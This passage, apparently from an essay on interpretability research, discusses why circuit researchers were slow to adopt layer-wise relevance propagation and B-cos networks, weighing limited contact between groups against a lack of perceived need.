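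Olah's documented rejection of saliency maps came before the move to language models, so it explains the early distance from LRP better than the later distance. By 2022 Ali and colleagues had a version of LRP that worked on transformers, but circuit researchers used plain gradients for another three years. They may have had too little contact with LRP researchers to switch sooner, or they may not have seen a need for anything better. The second explanation has some support, because Arora and colleagues developed a very similar attribution method at about the same time as the Berlin group, when the errors of plain gradients had become a practical problem.

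No cause is documented for B-cos networks. The most plausible causes are the effort of changing a model and the hub's move away from images just before the first B-cos paper appeared. The limited exchange may also need less explanation, because B-cos was a new method from a single group and had no version for language models until 2025. Most research of that kind goes unnoticed in neighbouring fields without anyone deciding to ignore it.
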